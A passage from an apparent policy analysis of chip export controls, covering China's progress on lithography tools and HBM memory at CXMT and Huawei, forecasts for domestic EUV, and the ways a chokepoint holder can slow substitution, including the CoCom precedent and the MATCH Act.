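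Part of the reason is that so many difficult parts have to work together. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers. Etching and deposition tools are also hard to build, but they don't need Zeiss-quality optics or a stage that positions every patch of the wafer to within a few nanometres. A fab uses many kinds of etching and deposition tools, so a newcomer can start with an easy step and improve its tools before trying a harder one.

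Chinese chipmakers also had more reason to try domestic tools for etching and deposition than for lithography. American companies lead in etching and deposition, and the 2022 controls cut off some of their best Chinese customers, while ASML could still sell many DUV machines to China. Making advanced chips without EUV also increases demand for etching and deposition tools, because each extra exposure requires more etching and often more deposition.

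The memory maker YMTC bought about half of its equipment from American suppliers before the 2022 restrictions. TrendForce reports that YMTC is now moving towards fabs with mostly Chinese tools. Its chips stack memory cells in many layers, so making them depends more on deep etching and deposition than on the finest lithography. Naura, China's largest toolmaker, had revenue of 27.1 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025, more than four times its total for 2020.

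Chinese tools can make up 40% of purchases without being able to do 40% of the hardest steps. In March 2026 SMIC's co-founder and the heads of YMTC, Naura and a Chinese design-software company described the country's tool industry as "small, fragmented, and weak". They were arguing for consolidation and may have exaggerated. But a process line can't run if any necessary tool is missing, so progress in the slowest tool category matters more than average progress.

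### When China might have its own machines

AI Futures Project has published the most explicit forecast of China's progress. The group measures how long ASML or the wider industry took to get from one milestone to another, then adds that time to a starting date for China.

| Technology | Earlier interval | Length | Chinese starting point | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUV for 7 nm | First DUV research machine to TSMC's 7 nm chips, 1988–2018 | 30 years | SMEE begins, 2002 | 2032 |
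| DUV for 7 nm | ASML's first DUV machine to TSMC's 7 nm chips, 1991–2018 | 27 years | SMEE's first similar machine, 2011 | 2038 |
| DUV for 7 nm | ASML's 2007 machines to the NXT:1980Di, 2015 | 8 years | Yuliangsheng prototype, 2025 | 2033 |
| DUV for 7 nm | ASML's 2007 machines to TSMC's 7 nm chips, 2018 | 11 years | Yuliangsheng prototype, 2025 | 2036 |
| EUV for 5 nm | Industry programme to TSMC's 5 nm chips, 1997–2020 | 23 years | National plan, 2015 | 2038 |
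| EUV for 5 nm | Industry programme to TSMC's 5 nm chips, 1997–2020 | 23 years | Serious work begins, about 2021 | 2044 |
| EUV for 5 nm | ASML's 2008 prototype to TSMC's 5 nm chips, 2020 | 12 years | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 2037 |
| EUV for 5 nm | ASML's 2006 prototype to TSMC's 5 nm chips, 2020 | 14 years | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 2039 |

Forecasts that start from a Chinese prototype are more convincing than those that start from SMEE, which never sold an immersion machine. The July 2026 news changes them very little. If Aishengna's machine matches the NXT:1950i, China is about where ASML was in 2009. ASML took six years from there to reach the NXT:1980Di, and TSMC's 7 nm chips followed three years later. At the same pace, China would have an equivalent machine in 2032 and equivalent chips in 2035.

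ASML's history is only one case, and China could move faster. Its engineers know which approaches worked, so they can skip others, such as xenon, which ASML tried before tin. China also has former ASML staff, stolen trade secrets, machines to take apart and a state fund of about $48 billion whose priorities include lithography. But ASML worked with the best chipmakers and with suppliers that already led the world in optics and lasers. China's chipmakers and suppliers have less experience, and the coalition's controls on other tools make it harder for them to test an EUV machine on advanced chips.

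AI could shorten the work considerably, since an EUV machine depends on millions of lines of code and better simulations could replace some experiments. But AI probably can't speed up every stage equally, because companies would still have to make the mirrors and run wafers through fabs for months at a time.

Forecasters also disagree less than their dates suggest, because they have different milestones in mind. People close to the Shenzhen project told Reuters that working chips were realistic by 2030. ASML took 11 years to get from its first test chips to its first commercial product. Counting from 2030, China would reach that stage in 2041 at the same pace, or about 2035 at twice the pace. UBS forecasts immersion machines in volume production within two to five years, but that forecast could be right even if the machines can't make 7 nm chips. DIGITIMES (2026) reports that assessments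 from UBS and Zeiss put domestic EUV 10 to 15 years away. Zeiss knows the optics better than anyone, but it also benefits commercially if people believe the optics can't be copied.

Ahn had already doubted in April 2026 that China could reach volume production with EUV within a decade, according to Lokmat Times' *China's EUV ambitions unlikely to materialize this decade*. Kwon Seok-joon of Sungkyunkwan University is more optimistic. He predicts a "Chinese ASML" by 2030 according to TrendForce's headline, but within a decade according to the article itself.

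On this evidence, China will probably have its own immersion machines in volume use for older chips by about 2030 and for 7 nm chips in the first half of the 2030s. Volume production with its own EUV machines is unlikely before 2035 and more likely in the late 2030s.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Domestic immersion DUV | Domestic EUV | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML's chief executive | 2024 | – | China 10 to 15 years behind | Knowledge of the technology, with a commercial interest |
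| Yuliangsheng | September 2025 | Mass production as early as 2027 | – | Target reported by the Financial Times |
| Chinese government | December 2025 | – | Working chips from the prototype by 2028 | Official goal, according to Reuters' sources |
| People close to the Shenzhen project | December 2025 | – | Working chips by 2030 | Inside knowledge, given anonymously to Reuters |
| Kwon Seok-joon | March 2026 | – | A "Chinese ASML" within a decade | Faster Chinese work on equipment |
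| Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis | March 2026 | Fully domestic machines by 2030 | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 | An industry analyst's judgement |
| Ahn Jin-ho | April 2026 | – | Volume production unlikely within a decade | Distance from a demonstration to volume production |
| AI Futures Project | June 2026 | Commercial 7 nm production, 2032–2038 | Commercial 5 nm production, 2037–2044 | ASML's development history |
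| UBS | September 2026 | High-volume production, 2028–2031 | Unlikely before 2036 | Chinese patents, especially on light sources |
| Zeiss | September 2026 | – | About 2036–2041 | A supplier's assessment, with a commercial interest |
| Langdao Silex | October 2026 | – | Light source in mass production, 2029–2031 | The company's own plan |

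## China's progress on its own AI memory

Chinese companies can make HBM without an EUV machine, so the coalition's hold on memory should weaken sooner than its hold on lithography. But for now, memory limits China's output of AI processors more than anything else. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) identified HBM as the bottleneck, and Epoch AI reaches the same conclusion for 2026. By contrast, 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* cites analysts who think 20,000 advanced wafers a month could be enough for several million AI chips a year.

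### How HBM is made

The memory chips in an HBM stack are DRAM, which holds the data a computer is working on. They sit on a base chip that passes data to the processor. Thousands of copper-filled holes run vertically through the chips, so the stack can move far more data at once than chips spread out on a circuit board.

| Step | What happens | US export controls on the tools |
|---|---|---|
| Etching the holes | Reactive gases cut deep, narrow holes in the silicon of a finished DRAM wafer | Partial |
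| Filling the holes | Machines line the holes and fill them with copper | Yes |
| Thinning | Grinders reduce the wafer to tens of thousandths of a millimetre | Limited |
| Cutting | Saws or lasers separate the chips without cracking them | No |
| Stacking | Machines align the chips and join them, usually with tiny bumps of solder | No |
| Inspection | Instruments look for gaps, dust and misaligned layers | No |

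The last column follows Epoch AI's list of stacking tools. China can buy most stacking equipment but has more trouble getting the machines that make the vertical connections.

Thin chips crack and warp easily, and one bad layer usually ruins the stack. If each layer survives with probability p, the share of working stacks with n layers is

stack yield = pⁿ

| Survival of each layer | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
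|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 0.95 | 66% | 54% | 44% |
| 0.85 | 27% | 14% | 7% |

Manufacturers test memory chips before stacking them, because each untested chip added to a stack makes it more likely that the stack contains a faulty one. In *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) estimate the yield of eight-layer HBM at CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker. They assume that 35% of the chips pass the test on the wafer and that 70% of those survive the later steps, which gives an overall yield of about 25%. At a 35% pass rate, only about one in 4,400 stacks of untested chips would have eight good ones.

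CXMT loses more output in making chips than in stacking them, according to figures from Wang and colleagues, although they call stacking its main obstacle. Perfect stacking would raise CXMT's output by 43%, while doubling the share of good chips on each wafer would raise it by 100%. Stacking losses would grow with taller stacks. A 70% yield over eight layers means that each layer survives about 96% of the time, and at that rate only 59% of 12-layer stacks would work.

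### CXMT's position in late 2026

The generations of HBM relevant to China are, from oldest to newest, HBM2, HBM2E, HBM3, HBM3E, HBM4 and HBM4E. In October 2026 Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that CXMT expected to start limited production of HBM3E within two months (summarised in Popa 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production*). The sources put CXMT's yield at 20% to 30%, against about 70% at SK Hynix. One said that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 in tests and would probably cost more than comparable foreign memory.

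If both companies cut the same number of chips from each wafer, CXMT would need almost three wafers to match the usable output of one SK Hynix wafer. CXMT's reported yield is close to the 25% that Wang and colleagues estimated in June for HBM3, which is easier to make.

Accounts differ on when production began. In August, a Reuters story in The Standard, *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports*, said that CXMT was already making small quantities of HBM3E and planned to expand in 2027. Those may have been the samples that the chip designers Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head were testing. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported on November 25 that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported on December 7 that limited production was under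 way, but it mostly repeats the October figures. CXMT hasn't disclosed whether any customer has qualified the product, according to The Investor.

CXMT has missed earlier dates. According to Mujtaba's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*, it delayed HBM3 to the second half of 2026. In June, Wang and colleagues thought CXMT was increasingly likely to skip HBM3 and concentrate on HBM3E. A smaller Chinese company, JHICC, is working on HBM2 with older processes. In January, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) described both companies as still in early stages of verification.

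### Huawei's memory and YMTC's role

Huawei's Ascend processors are the main Chinese alternative to NVIDIA's. In September 2025 Huawei announced two memories of its own design for the Ascend 950 (王, 2026, *华为定制HBM方案曝光*). The cheaper one, HiBL 1.0, is meant for recommendation systems and for the stage when an AI model processes a prompt. The faster one, HiZQ 2.0, is meant for training models and generating answers.

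Huawei hasn't named the manufacturer of either memory. Epoch AI thinks the cheaper memory is probably closer to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM used in phones, and that CXMT probably makes it. A purported photograph of the processor shows the memory too far from the computing chips for HBM. The faster memory has to be HBM or something very similar. Epoch AI assumes it comes from CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, with some smuggled supply.

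The smuggled share could be larger than Epoch AI assumes, because Downing found no Chinese HBM in volume production. Huawei has used foreign HBM before. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, its best processor in 2025, found HBM from Samsung or SK Hynix.

Huawei is also working on a more ambitious design, which it will present at a conference on February 16, 2027. It has 4,096 data connections, twice as many as the HBM4 standard, and joins five layers by hybrid bonding, which connects copper directly to copper without solder. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) also reports that its data pins are twice as dense as those in the Korean companies' current products. It isn't clear whether Huawei intends to use the design with its Ascend processors.

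Huawei's method bonds whole wafers together, so a manufacturer can't leave out the faulty chips. If 35% of the chips on each wafer worked, only about 0.5% of five-layer stacks would have no faulty chip. If 90% worked, 59% of stacks would have none. Spare circuits could make some faulty stacks usable, but the design probably needs much better wafers than CXMT can make for HBM today.

YMTC could help with the bonding because it already uses hybrid bonding in volume to make flash memory, which stores data permanently but is too slow to replace HBM. Its affiliate XMC is developing HBM, and Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT. In early 2026, Tom's Hardware expected CXMT and XMC to reach volume production of HBM3 in 2026 or 2027 (*Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*).

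### The stock of foreign HBM

Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of HBM before the American controls of December 2024 took effect. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that 11.4 million came from Samsung, which shipped 7 million of them in the month between the announcement and the start of the controls, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. Each stack holds 16 gigabytes, and an Ascend 910C needs eight stacks, so the stock was enough for about 1.6 million processors.

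SemiAnalysis expected the stock to run out by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI thinks some of it lasted into 2026. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stacks, or about 166 million GB, and lost a fifth of that to packaging faults. Huawei's production through the end of 2025 used about 97 million GB of the remaining 133 million, which left enough for some 280,000 more processors. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the remaining memory in 2026. A few months of heavy buying therefore seems to have softened the cutoff for about two years.

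Smuggling adds to China's stock of HBM. Stan's *HBM smuggling* (2026) describes a report by The Information that smugglers move HBM through Hong Kong and hide it in decoy processors, and that Huawei has told some customers to find their own HBM. According to Wang and colleagues, companies outside China also mount HBM in partly assembled products that they can still legally export, and Chinese buyers move it to their own processors.

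Epoch AI estimates that HBM smuggled in 2026 is enough for 80,000 Huawei processors. It infers this from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls the result highly speculative.

### How many AI processors the memory could support

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026.

| Processor | Source of its memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
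| Ascend 950PR | Slower Chinese memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Remaining stock and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Half of these processors avoid the shortage by using a different kind of memory. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, a limitation that matters less when a model processes a prompt than when it generates an answer. Huawei has redesigned a product to need less of the scarce input, as magnet makers did with rare earths, but the result is useful for fewer tasks.

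Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 processors with Chinese HBM is probably too high for 2026. 中财网's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026) describes a broker's report that the 950DT will be supplied in volume only from late 2026 or early 2027. In 2025, SemiAnalysis made a forecast similar to Epoch AI's, expecting CXMT to make 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of the older 910C. But the two estimates aren't independent, because Epoch AI starts from SemiAnalysis's figures for CXMT's wafers.

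CXMT devoted 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis expects this to rise to 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished processor. It also assumes Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, 70% in 2027 and 65% in 2028, plus everything XMC makes.

The next table is a rough calculation based on those assumptions. Memory per wafer is inferred from Epoch AI's results for 2026 and 2028, with 2027 set halfway between them. The ranges depend on how much memory each processor gets.

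| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM wafers behind the year's processors | 120,000 | 420,000 | 800,000 |
| Usable memory per wafer | 260 GB | 390 GB | 520 GB |
| Huawei processors | 240,000 | 400,000–800,000 | About 1 million |
| Processors from Cambricon and others | 70,000 | 300,000–450,000 | 450,000–900,000 |

Huawei's processor output grows more slowly than its memory supply because each processor needs more memory each year. The calculation assumes 96 GB per processor in 2026, between 144 and 288 GB in 2027, and 288 GB in 2028. It also assumes that CXMT doubles the usable memory it gets from each wafer by 2028. If CXMT's yields don't improve, Huawei could make only about half as many processors that year.

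Estimates based on processor wafers are higher. JP Morgan expects Cambricon alone to make 300,000 to 350,000 processors in 2026 and 450,000 to 480,000 in 2027, according to 3DTested. Chinese HBM could supply only a fraction of the 2026 processors, so Cambricon would need foreign memory for most of the rest. Popa reports that Cambricon's latest sales missed expectations as chip supply tightened, which suggests it couldn't get enough chips.

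Processor counts also understate how far China trails the coalition. Epoch AI measures computing power in units of NVIDIA's H100 processor, which first shipped in 2022. Huawei's 1.5 million processors in 2026 equal about 880,000 H100s, while NVIDIA's output that year equals 23 million. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei could produce the equivalent of roughly 1 million H100s in 2028, or about 1% of NVIDIA's output that year.

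The reasons for that gap change over time. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, NVIDIA's lead in computing power per gigabyte grows from 2.7 times to 9 times. China could therefore become much less dependent on foreign HBM and still be far behind, because SMIC can't match TSMC's processes.

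Production could grow much faster by 2030. In an optimistic scenario, Chinese companies process 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of that year and use 30% of them for HBM. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could then produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Epoch expects NVIDIA to make in 2028.

### What the world memory shortage changes

Demand from AI data centres has caused a worldwide shortage of DRAM, and CXMT has profited greatly. Its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $7.3 billion, about eight times that of a year earlier. Wang and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to prices, which rose 57% from the previous quarter, while CXMT's memory shipments rose only 11%. Global Times' *Two memory chipmakers push ahead with IPOs* (2026) reports that CXMT forecast a net profit of 66 billion to 75 billion yuan for the first half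 of the year. That is about twice the losses it had accumulated over the previous decade, and more than twice what it planned to raise by selling shares.

CXMT's profits don't automatically lead to more HBM, because ordinary DRAM currently earns it a higher margin and yields more than three times as much memory per wafer. CXMT's share prospectus doesn't mention HBM. Wang and colleagues still expect the company to expand HBM production, because they assume the Chinese government will press it to.

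In an emergency, Beijing could order CXMT to switch more of its ordinary DRAM production to HBM. CXMT should be able to process about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, so using 30% of its capacity for HBM would mean 105,000 wafers a month, over three times the planned amount. CXMT would also need higher yields and more machines to etch and fill the vertical holes in HBM chips.

Because of the shortage, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron can sell whatever they make to other customers, so they lose little by obeying the coalition's controls on HBM. Chinese buyers can pay several times the normal price for HBM from unofficial channels, and Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese companies raised the prices of their AI processors by 20% to 50% in September.

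Cutting CXMT off from chipmaking equipment would hurt the coalition more, because CXMT has about 10% of the world's DRAM revenue and losing part of its output would make memory even scarcer for everyone. Apple had been negotiating to buy Chinese memory, according to Fortune's *CXMT's blockbuster IPO will test whether China's memory makers are ready* (2026). Kong Tuan Yuen of the National University of Singapore expects most global companies to use CXMT only as a secondary source, though that is still valuable in a shortage.

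### How far behind CXMT is

| Generation | Mass production by the leaders | CXMT | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | About 2016 | Reportedly 2024 | About 8 years |
| HBM3 | 2022 | Planned for the second half of 2026, may be skipped | At least 4 years |
| HBM3E | 2024 | Small quantities in late 2026, expansion planned for 2027 | 2 to 3 years |
| HBM4 | 2026 | No date | Unknown |

CXMT's lag seems to be shrinking quickly, but the dates understate it because they compare mass production at SK Hynix or Samsung with small quantities at CXMT. If CXMT's HBM3E performs like HBM3, CXMT is also about four years behind on quality. The Investor reports that people familiar with the company estimate the lag at three to five years, which fits the evidence better than two years.

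CXMT will probably find the next step harder. The leading manufacturers had started supplying samples of HBM4E by mid-2026, but they still have trouble with cracked chips and overheating in 12-layer HBM4. CXMT has much less experience with tall stacks. Its next DRAM process is possible without EUV, as Micron showed with a similar one, but it will be harder to manufacture. Huawei's plans for a processor in late 2028 imply memory between HBM3E and HBM4, according to Epoch AI. Even if Huawei's suppliers deliver that memory on time, they will still be two to four years behind the leaders.

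China could catch up faster in quantity than in quality. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT's share of the world's HBM wafers to rise from 1% in 2025 to 12% in 2028. By the earlier formula, a rival that starts at 1% halves the holder's leverage when it reaches 10%. CXMT would reach 10% of wafers in 2028, but it gets less usable memory from each wafer than its rivals do, so 2029 or 2030 is a more likely date for the halving. The coalition's leverage over HBM would then have a half-life of roughly four to five years from 2025.

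## What a chokepoint holder can do to slow substitution

A chokepoint holder can slow substitution by keeping its leverage in reserve, which gives the target less reason to build alternatives, but it gets nothing from the chokepoint in the meantime. The coalition is losing its hold on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) partly because it restricted sales. Chinese companies could buy HBM freely before December 2024, so they had much less reason to pay CXMT to develop its own.

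Suppose, for illustration, that leverage falls in a straight line and halves in five years if the holder uses it, or in ten years if it doesn't. After five years, a holder that began a cutoff at once has half of its leverage left, and one that waited has three-quarters. Waiting makes sense only if the holder expects a more important dispute later. That could be the enforcement of a future AI agreement, because the states behind it would want a violator to still depend on their chips when it breaks the agreement. But if the target builds alternatives equally fast either way, a holder that waits loses just as much leverage without having used it.

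A threat can erode leverage nearly as much as a cutoff. Japan kept approving shipments of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea in 2019 but still lost nearly three-quarters of the leverage it had from the chemical in less than two years.

Lost leverage can also reduce what a holder can obtain by more than one might expect. In the bargaining model of *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026), a cutoff puts political pressure on both governments, and the target's concession is worth half the difference:

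concession = ½ × (pressure on the target − pressure on the holder)

If the pressure on the target is 10 and the pressure on the holder is 4, the concession is worth 3. If substitution halves the pressure on the target to 5, the concession falls by five-sixths, to 0.5. In the model, the target can also absorb some losses before any pressure builds, and more if its public supports holding out.

### Why a promise of restraint is hard to believe

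Clayton and colleagues work out when a chokepoint holder gains by limiting its own power. In their model, governments first decide how strongly to favour domestic alternatives. The holder then tells foreign firms what they must pay or do to keep access to its input, and it cuts off any firm that refuses.

A chokepoint holder can slow substitution by binding itself to demand less than it could. Suppose a firm earns 100 with the input and 60 without it. The holder can demand 40, leaving the firm with 60. If domestic alternatives improve as more firms use them, the firm might earn 65 by avoiding the foreign input from the start. The firm's government, foreseeing this, blocks the input, and the holder gets nothing. If the holder could bind itself to take only 20, the firm would keep 80, more than the 65 it might earn otherwise, and would go on buying.

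Clayton and colleagues prove that a chokepoint holder gains by committing to take a small enough share. Their proof uses a simple model of financial services, which become more useful as more firms join the same network. Without a commitment, governments in the model cut themselves off completely. Clayton and colleagues call this outcome extreme, and the effect is probably weaker for physical inputs such as chips.

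The promise is hard to believe because the holder could break it once the target had given up on alternatives. *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* (2026) describes the multilateral institutions that the United States built after the Second World War as commitment devices. No comparable institution limits Washington's power to restrict chip sales. The Trump administration stopped sales of NVIDIA's H20 processor to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. A Chinese company choosing between NVIDIA and Huawei has to plan much further than three months ahead.

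The coalition also wants to keep the best AI processors out of China altogether, which the model leaves out. A promise to keep selling them would defeat that aim. An AI agreement could make restraint more believable by listing the violations that justify a cutoff and requiring several governments to approve it, but waiting for their approval would give the violator time to stock up.

### Widening controls to parts, servicing and know-how

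A target that can't buy chips may still be able to buy the machines that make them, or the parts for those machines. The United States has therefore kept extending its controls. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno 2025), the December 2024 rules added 24 types of chipmaking equipment. Under those rules, the United States also claims authority over controlled equipment from any foreign plant that contains even one American chip.

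Controls on parts look promising where Chinese suppliers are weak, as they are for immersion machines. But such controls also give other countries a reason to buy elsewhere. Lind and Mastanduno report that foreign satellite makers avoided American parts after similar restrictions, and that American firms' share of the world market fell from 63% in 1998 to 41% in 2005. Other causes may have contributed to the fall.

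Withholding servicing goes further than a ban on new sales, because the machines a target already has also deteriorate. The disadvantage is that every other foreign customer learns that its own machines depend on American approval.

China uses the same approach in rare earths. In December 2023 it banned exports of technology for extracting and separating them and for making some magnets. The ban hasn't stopped Lynas from learning to separate heavy rare earths in Malaysia.

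### Bringing in allies

The MATCH Act would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to bring their controls on China into line with Washington's. If they didn't, the United States would restrict their equipment makers itself. An earlier version would have banned servicing of restricted machines in China. Negotiators replaced the ban with a requirement that companies get American permission, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Licensing suits a chokepoint holder that wants to save some leverage for later, because the holder can allow the servicing that keeps the machines running and still threaten to stop it.

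Dutch trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament in November that the bill goes "way too far" and that his government would ask Washington not to enforce it, according to Stan's *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (2026). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers. EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said there that controls between allies must be "agreed, not imposed", according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026).

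The Netherlands has a lot to lose from the MATCH Act. China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's revenue this year, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. Beijing might also retaliate against the Netherlands to discourage others from siding with Washington, according to Reiners (2026) in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*. Reiners expects the White House to have discretion over how strictly it applies the law, so passing the bill wouldn't guarantee a tight cutoff.

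Delays between American and allied rules have already weakened the coalition's leverage, because Chinese chipmakers stocked up on machines in the meantime. The 150 days could let them stockpile again. At its 2025 rate, ASML ships about 54 immersion machines in that time. If a third of them went to China, those 18 machines would nearly match what Aishengna plans to build in 2027. The coalition could avoid this by agreeing on the rules privately and applying them everywhere on the same day, but a public fight in Congress makes that impossible.

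### What happened under CoCom

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) is the main precedent for a long technology cutoff by allies. From 1949 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used it to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc, working informally without a treaty. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that CoCom had three problems that are already returning in the controls on China.

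CoCom's members meant to control a narrow set of military technologies, but their lists grew because civilian technology also strengthened the Soviet military and American presidents used export controls to punish Soviet conduct. Members of Congress also attacked officials who let anything through. In the 1980s the Pentagon insisted on controlling personal computers sold in ordinary shops. Longer lists were harder to enforce, and allies resented them more because they lost more trade.

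Allies did not always uphold the export controls on the Soviet bloc. During the détente of the 1970s, members of CoCom, the group that coordinated Western controls, requested exceptions by the thousand each year, and the United States asked for many of them. Japan's Toshiba Machine had refused to sell the Soviet Union advanced milling machines but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar ones. The Toshiba machines helped the Soviet navy make quieter submarine propellers. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, Washington tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet pipeline, but European governments told the companies to keep supplying it.

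Technology also leaked. The US Defense Department estimated that Soviet acquisition of Western technology cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. CoCom still seems to have caused some delay. In 1978 a former head of the Pentagon's export-control programme estimated that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Both estimates came from interested parties, and Lind and Mastanduno stress that it is hard to separate the effect of the controls from the failings of the Soviet economy.

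They expect the controls on China to work less well than CoCom's controls on the Soviet bloc. Soviet factories struggled to use the technology they obtained, while Chinese companies are good at absorbing and improving it. The Soviet bloc accounted for at most 10% of CoCom members' trade, but China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Those countries also see China as less of a threat than Washington does.

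### Why chip controls might hold better

Supporters of the controls can accept much of this history and still reject the conclusion. *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Chen and Tozzi, 2026) calls for the United States to rally its partners, which assumes that diplomacy can fix weak coordination. Several features of chipmaking support that view.

Lind and Mastanduno themselves accept that the United States and its partners control the key technology. CoCom failed to control personal computers because so many companies sold them, but only ASML sells EUV machines, and it says it has sold none to China. Although some know-how has leaked, that is a better record than CoCom's on milling machines.

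The technology also keeps advancing. Soviet engineers often finished copying a Western production line only after the West had replaced it. A Chinese EUV machine could likewise be outdated by the time it works. It would still be useful, though. Lind and Mastanduno point out that the Soviet Union remained a dangerous military rival for decades with inferior technology.

The disagreement over CoCom is partly about what counts as success. It looks like a failure if the aim was to stop the Soviet Union from being a military rival, but a modest success if the aim was to delay Soviet electronics by a few years. Such a delay could be enough to enforce an AI agreement. The precedent is more worrying for AI processors than for lithography machines, because processors are small and numerous. It is most worrying for a coalition that keeps adding ordinary products to its control list and loses its allies'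 support for controlling the few that matter most.

### Selling cheaply and selling older products

A holder can also slow substitution by selling more. Clayton and colleagues note that subsidised exports build dependence by giving foreign buyers less reason to use alternatives. Low rare-earth prices helped bankrupt Molycorp in 2015, although there is little evidence that China lowered them for that purpose.

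Cutting prices is expensive for a dominant seller. China supplies roughly 32,000 of the 40,000 tonnes of refined magnet rare earths that the rest of the world uses each year. If it cut its price by $10 a kilogram, it would lose $320 million a year, while other governments could protect the remaining 8,000 tonnes of production with price floors for $80 million a year. Price cuts therefore work best against targets that don't notice them or can't agree to fund price floors. In memory chips, the coalition's companies are currently selling at high prices because of a world shortage, which has also made CXMT rich.

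Selling older products can also keep buyers dependent. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that the United States should sell China enough chips to keep its developers reliant on American technology. This is plausible because developers who write programs for NVIDIA's software have to rework them to run on Huawei's chips. The sales also take customers and revenue from Huawei.

The results are hard to judge because sales have been irregular. From December 2025 to May 2026, the Commerce Department approved exports of 879,868 NVIDIA and AMD processors to China, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to send (Inquisitr, *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China*, 2026). The government was to receive a cut of the revenue from almost 580,000 NVIDIA processors (Political Wire, *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China*,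 2026). But the records list the chips as "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026).

NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion of licensed processors to China in its third quarter but then stopped shipping them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an assumed $25,000 each, that is about 96,000 processors, or a sixth of the number approved.

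Selling older chips also gives China a lot of computing power. If all 580,000 NVIDIA processors were H200s, which Washington now licenses, they would provide about two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei's estimated output for 2026. And the target can refuse to become dependent. Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20 in 2025, much as governments in Clayton and colleagues' model tax the holder's input. So far, Chinese buyers' supply has been too unsteady to keep them loyal, but it has not been cut off completely, which would do the most harm.

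### Where the measures stood in early December 2026

| Measure | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales of Blackwell-class processors to China for at least 18 months and restricts remote use of chips abroad | Due to join the annual defence bill, not yet law |
| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or inventory checks for exported AI chips | Same |
| MATCH Act | Extends American equipment controls to allied companies | Same |
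| Licences for H200 processors | Allow sales to China case by case | Available, but NVIDIA has stopped shipping |
| Chinese ban on rare-earth technology exports | Withholds methods for separation and for some magnets | In place since 2023, with no sign of repeal |
| Wider Chinese rare-earth controls of October 2025 | Cover more elements, and foreign goods that contain them | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |

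Faisal reports that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on December 3 to attach the three American bills to the defence bill. He was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the three bills will probably become law. But Congress left a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, out of last year's defence bill after NVIDIA lobbied against it with White House support.

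The Commerce Department has also moved to stop Chinese AI companies from using data centres abroad, according to Reiners. Chip controls are less effective if the target can rent the same chips elsewhere.

### How much illegal diversion changes the timing

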